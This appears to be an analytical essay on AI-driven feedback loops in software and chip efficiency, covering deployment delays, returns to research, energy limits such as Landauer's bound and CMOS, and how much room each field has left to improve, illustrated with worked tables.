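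Old chips also stay in use for years when computing power is scarce. Wccftech quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that H100 rental prices had risen 20% since the start of 2026. Rental prices for the A100, a chip from 2020, had risen nearly 15%.

Old chips still in use delay gains in hardware efficiency, but they don't permanently lower its growth rate. If spending doubles every year and new chips improve by 49% a year, the average efficiency of all chips in use also improves by 49% a year, but it stays about 1.1 years behind the newest chips. If spending grows only 20% a year, it stays about 2.9 years behind. Both figures leave out the retirement of old chips. When progress in new chips speeds up, the average takes time to reach the faster rate of improvement. That delay is shorter during an investment boom and longer during a slump.

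Software gains don't always reach every computer in use either. A method that relies on 4-bit arithmetic saves little on chips without circuits for it, and code written for Nvidia's chips may need rewriting to run on Google's. Forethought lists algorithms designed for new hardware among the slowest kinds of software progress.

### High returns with a slow loop

A long delay can hold back a feedback loop even if the returns to research are very high. To isolate this effect, imagine two fields in which AI does all the research. One resembles chip technology, with returns of r = 5 and a two-year cycle, and the other resembles software, with r = 1.2 and a three-month cycle. The calculation assumes that:

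- each field's initial research effort would double efficiency in a year if discoveries took effect at once;
- everything discovered during a cycle goes into use at its end, on the entire stock;
- AI labour then rises in proportion to efficiency, while everything else stays fixed;
- there is no penalty for parallel work, no shortage of equipment or experiments, and no physical limit.

Efficiency and cumulative research both start at 1, and efficiency equals cumulative research raised to the power r. For comparison, the table includes the r = 5 field without a delay.

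| Years since the start | r = 5, no delay | r = 5, two-year cycle | r = 1.2, three-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1 time | 2.0 times |
| 2 | Infinite (after 1.8 years) | 3.4 times | 4.2 times |
| 3 | – | 3.4 times | 9.7 times |
| 4 | – | 54 times | 26 times |

A delay postpones the effect of high returns but doesn't cancel it. Without a delay, the r = 5 field reaches infinity before the delayed version has its first improved product in use. With the delay, it trails the r = 1.2 field for almost four years, then jumps ahead because its returns are so high that it achieves more in two completed cycles than the other field does in 16.

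Whether the chip-like field overtakes the software-like field depends on how long its gains are assumed to take to reach use. If each discovery took a full two years, instead of reaching use at the end of the cycle, the chip-like field would have improved 3.4-fold after four years. If its cycle lasted six years, as it might for a new manufacturing process, it would have improved 21-fold after six years, compared with about 300-fold for the software-like field.

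Software efficiency also currently grows faster, at sixfold a year compared with 49% for FLOP per dollar. With these starting rates, the same calculation gives a 7.4-fold improvement in chips after four years, a level software passes after 15 months. Replacing the fleet gradually instead of all at once would put chips further behind, though chips people designed before the start would keep arriving during the first cycle.

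80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a similar gap in timing. A loop through algorithms alone might take months, while loops through chips and robots might take 5 to 20 years. But the article argues that the evidence for the chip loop is stronger, because more computing power has reliably brought AI companies more revenue, which pays for more chips.

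### Which delays AI could shorten

AI can most easily shorten the steps that consist of thinking and calculation. Better verification could find more faults before tape-out, when fixing them doesn't require making another batch of chips. In the schedule TrendForce reported, about seven months passed between Rubin's tape-out and its final design, and a first version with fewer faults might have saved some of that time.

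In a chip factory, AI could read measurements from test wafers and choose the next settings to try. TSMC said in July 2026 that test chips on its A14 process had reached close to 90% of the intended device performance, about two years before planned volume production. Better-chosen experiments could close the remaining gap sooner because fewer would be needed, but each test wafer would still take time to pass through the machines.

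Speeding up one calculation often saves little time overall. According to Nvidia, Samsung has used Nvidia's software to calculate mask patterns up to 20 times as fast. If that calculation took two weeks of the year between tape-out and shipment, a 20-fold speedup would save about 13 days, or less than 4% of the year. If AI cut chip design from two years to one day, the first production units would still arrive about a year after the design was finished.

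AI could also help companies plan construction and coordinate suppliers. TSMC has been working with builders and equipment suppliers to bring its schedules forward, and the earlier date in Arizona suggests the original schedule had some slack. It has also converted machines from its 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips. AI might find more ways to use existing factories, and it could favour chip designs that don't need new factories.

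Physical steps are harder to speed up. Builders have to put up clean rooms, and suppliers have to make the equipment that goes in them. TSMC said in July 2026 that it expected no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but a much larger expansion might require ASML and its suppliers to build new factories. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year, partly because memory is scarce.

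Power and permits depend on people outside the chip industry. In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for a permit for its fourth Arizona factory while building the third, Focus Taiwan reported. AI could prepare an application faster, but officials decide how long to spend reviewing it. A government that wanted more chips quickly could shorten that review without AI.

Companies also choose some delays. Zhang reports that TSMC will wait until 2030 to adopt ASML's newest type of lithography machine, High-NA EUV, because it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough by then. Some competitors plan to use it sooner. If AI made faster chips much more valuable, TSMC might accept higher costs and more defects to get them earlier.

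Forethought expects that rapid software progress would produce AI able to invent faster ways of building factories. It sees no obvious physical reason why doubling the supply of computing power must take years, since fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their total number of brains, in days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and the comparison doesn't show how to build a chip factory. The first attempts to build faster would still have to use today's machines and suppliers.

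## How far each kind of efficiency can still rise

Neither kind of efficiency can rise forever. Software efficiency has a limit because no program will give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist, and hardware efficiency has one because an ordinary chip turns some energy into heat with every operation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software efficiency can still rise by about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and chip efficiency by 2 to 6. If effective compute keeps improving AI as it has so far, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would produce about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

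### Why a distant limit also allows a higher top speed

The returns to research, r, should fall as a limit gets closer, and a field that AI has fully automated stops accelerating once r drops below 1. A more distant limit therefore gives progress longer to accelerate. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls by the same amount with each software doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If it starts at r₀, it reaches 1 when software has covered this share of the distance, counted in doublings:

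1 − 1/r₀

That is a sixth of the way if r starts at 1.2, and 58% of the way if it starts at 2.4. The next table shows the fastest pace relative to the pace just after full automation, calculated from their equation with the other inputs at their medians.

| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | Top pace if r starts at 1.2 | Top pace if r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 times | 9 times |
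| 11 | 1.3 times | 60 times |
| 16 | 1.5 times | 360 times |

At the median r of 1.2, how far efficiency can still rise has little effect on the speed of progress. At 2.4 the effect is very large, but another limit would probably apply first. The two highest values would make effective compute double in half a day or less, which is faster than Forethought's rough theoretical maximum of one doubling a day.

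The steady fall in r is an assumption, and Forethought accepts that it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if further gains need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. The history of chips gives some support to the second possibility, since transistor density doubled about 22 times between 1971 and 2014 with no obvious decline in r.

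### Software: the distance to human learning

Forethought first estimates how much less efficient the training of a human-level AI would be than human learning. It estimates that a person's brain does the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP while learning, or about 10^15 operations a second for 30 years. For the AI, it assumed in March 2025 that a future GPT-6 would be as big a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2, which implies a training run of 10^29 FLOP. If the AI's operations are as useful as the brain's, the AI needs 100,000 times as much computation (5 orders of magnitude) to learn as much.

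The 10^29 figure now looks too high, given Kaplan's figure of less than 10^26 FLOP for most Claude models released in 2026. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that the largest models could have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models.

These models can't yet do everything a human researcher does, so 10^26 FLOP may not be enough with today's methods. If today's methods would need 10^28 FLOP, software is 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. If companies then improve their methods enough to reach human level with 10^26 FLOP, they will have used up two of those four orders of magnitude, leaving less room for an intelligence explosion afterwards.

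| Training run of the first human-level AI | Gap to human learning | Further room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP (Forethought's note on limits) | 5 | 4–10 | 9–15 |
| 10^28 FLOP (Davidson and Houlden) | 2–6 | 4–10 | 6–16 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 4–10 | 6–12 |

All the entries after the first column are in orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden widened their gap of 4 to a range of 2 to 6 because they were unsure both how much compute the AI's training would take and how much computation the brain does. (The summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives a total of 13 for software, but its main text gives 12. The difference is small compared with the ranges.)

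One objection to the comparison is that the 10^24 FLOP leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. The human genome holds at most about 10^9 bits, far too few to store much of what an adult knows, so evolution mostly supplied a learning method. AI researchers would have to find one as good. The brain shows that such a method exists, but we can't infer from this how hard it is to find.

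### Software: beyond the brain

The brain's efficiency isn't the upper limit either. Open Philanthropy's report on the brain's computing power compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when you have seen only one bridge. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but a new bridge might need fewer.

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which learning could become more efficient than a person's:

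| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Far more training data for a network of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only what the job needs | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning method | 3 to 30 times |
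| Copies that share what they know directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Forethought reduced the 14 to 10 because some of the gains probably overlap. It then added the midpoint of 4 and 10, which is 7, to the gap of 5 to get 12.

The first row, which has by far the widest range, is based on the Chinchilla research on balancing a model's size against its training data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model should get about 20 pieces of data for each parameter, or adjustable number. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, its nearest equivalent to parameters, but takes in only 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one piece per second. By this rule, a smaller network with much more experience could match the brain using about 30,000 times less computation. But the rule describes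 Transformers, which need far more data than people do to learn a subject, and it may not hold for a method that learns like a brain. One piece of data per second is also an arbitrary way to count what a person sees and hears.

The other rows are mostly guesses. Almost all of their low ends are 3, which suggests these come from a feeling that each source must contribute something rather than from measurement.

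Past gains are much smaller than those in this table. The largest improvement they cite is a 100-fold drop over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2. Even the older estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain, is only 4.3 orders of magnitude. Much of that gain came from methods that work best in large training runs, so some of the 12 orders of magnitude may be out of reach on a fixed stock of chips.

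By 12 orders of magnitude, Davidson and Houlden mean that a training run of fixed size could produce a much more capable AI, as if it had used up to 10^12 times as much compute with the original methods. They don't claim an equal saving in compute, which would eventually let someone train a human-level AI with 10^17 FLOP, an amount a single H100 could perform in under two minutes at peak speed.

That makes the figure hard to test, because nobody knows what such an AI could do. Training efficiency is already only loosely linked to ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that pretraining loss at OpenAI has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in capabilities. Conversely, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored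 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Forethought's estimate covers only training efficiency, so gains from other sources, such as better use of computation while a model answers, would add to it.

### Landauer's limit

Chips have a firmer limit, which comes from physics. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

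E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

One joule can therefore power at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit result erases 8 of the 16 input bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 erasures to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. It estimates that today's chips perform 10^13 operations per joule, so the ceiling is about 6.5 orders of magnitude higher.

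Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer, which could run each step backwards, would avoid most erasures and could in principle be more energy-efficient than the limit allows for conventional computers, but nobody has built a competitive one.

### What ordinary transistors could reach

The estimate of 2 orders of magnitude within present technology comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. The paper adds up the energy that an extremely efficient CMOS chip would need for one operation on 4-bit numbers.

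Some of the energy goes into switching transistors. A switch operating at Landauer's limit would make constant errors because heat could flip it at random, so a reliable one needs 10 to 100 times as much energy. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in each operation. Including the control circuits, transistors might switch 30 to 3,000 times per operation.

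The rest goes into charging the wires between transistors:

wire energy = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Switching and wiring each take about 5 × 10^−17 joules at the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges. They randomly sampled all the uncertain quantities many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation should take about 16 times as much energy, so this equals 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, so efficiency could rise by a factor of about 207. One standard deviation is a factor of five, which puts the possible gain between roughly 40 and 1,000 times.

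Some of that room has gone since the H100 came out in 2022. Four years at the longer-term rate in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) would be a 3.8-fold gain, leaving room for a further gain of about 54-fold, or 1.7 orders of magnitude.

Even this gain would require more than the chip industry was planning. A 2022 industry road map that Ho and colleagues use projects that the spacing of transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, the voltage will fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts, and the capacitance of the wires will stay the same. Putting those figures into the wire formula, with the same number of wires, gives a 1.7-fold gain. Most of the rest would have to come from much lower voltages, at which transistors leak more current and switch more slowly, and from circuits with less overhead.

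*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, is far more pessimistic and puts the minimum energy for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (10^−13 joules) per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues, but they estimate about 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one. A minimum of 100 femtojoules also equals Forethought's figure for today's chips, so it would leave no room for improvement. It seems to describe current circuits more than a limit, and Ho and colleagues' calculation remains the better guide. No newer estimate from first principles seems to exist.

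Their calculation could still be too optimistic for real workloads, because it mainly counts the wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Fetching one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5,000 femtojoules, and fetching a 16-bit number takes roughly 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that moving data dominates energy use and that peak operations per watt don't predict how much energy a real workload will use. Designers can reduce the energy needed to move data by using shorter numbers, skipping zeros or doing arithmetic next to the memory.

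The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10^15 operations a second, it is roughly 35 times as energy-efficient as an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. Ho and colleagues' limit for 4-bit arithmetic is about 100 times the brain's efficiency. Both ratios depend on the 10^15 figure, which is very uncertain.

### From operations per joule to FLOP per dollar

None of these limits applies directly to FLOP per dollar, which counts only the price of the chip. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 costing $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Adding the two shows how much each could matter:

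| What changes | Computation per dollar of chips and electricity |
|---|---|
| Energy efficiency rises 207-fold, chips cost the same per FLOP | 1.1 times |
| Chips become free, energy efficiency stays the same | 11 times |
| Energy efficiency and FLOP per dollar of chips both rise 207-fold | 207 times |
| Energy efficiency rises 207-fold and chips become free | 2,300 times |

Cheaper manufacturing can keep raising FLOP per dollar for a while after energy efficiency stalls, until electricity becomes the main cost. At a constant electricity price, the 207-fold limit on gains in operations per joule allows at most a 2,300-fold gain in computation per dollar. In practice, heat ties FLOP per dollar more closely to energy efficiency. A chip that does ten times as many operations a second at the same energy per operation gives off ten times as much heat, and cooling it soon becomes difficult and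 expensive.

### Which field has more room

Software efficiency probably has more room to rise than the efficiency of ordinary (CMOS) chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has 6 to 16 orders of magnitude left, while CMOS seems to have 1.7. The remaining gains would be about equal only if the first human-level AI needed just 10^26 FLOP and nothing could learn more efficiently than a brain. It is much less certain that software has more room than all possible chips, because Landauer's limit is 6.5 orders of magnitude away, which is near the low end of the software range.

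The chip estimates are also better founded than the software estimate. Physics sets Landauer's limit exactly, and engineers can check most of the quantities in the CMOS estimate. The software total depends on a list of guesses, and new evidence could easily move it by several orders of magnitude.

Software efficiency is also approaching its limit faster. The next table shows how long it would take to reach each limit if software efficiency kept growing sixfold a year and energy efficiency 40% a year.

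| Distance | Orders of magnitude | Years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software, low estimate | 6 | 8 |
| Software, central estimate | 12 | 15 |
| Chips, CMOS | 1.7 | 12 |
| Chips, Landauer's limit | 6.5 | 44 |

The CMOS limit could weaken the chip feedback loop long before chips reach it. When Epoch AI published Ho and colleagues' work, it warned that returns to hardware research might diminish rapidly if the limits are close. Forethought estimates that r for chips is 4. If r fell steadily from there to zero at the CMOS limit, and FLOP per dollar rose in step with energy efficiency, r would drop below 1 after about a 20-fold improvement. If chips could approach Landauer's limit instead, r would drop below 1 only after a 75,000-fold improvement. But approaching that limit would take new devices and materials, and research on those is the slowest kind of chip research to reach a data centre.
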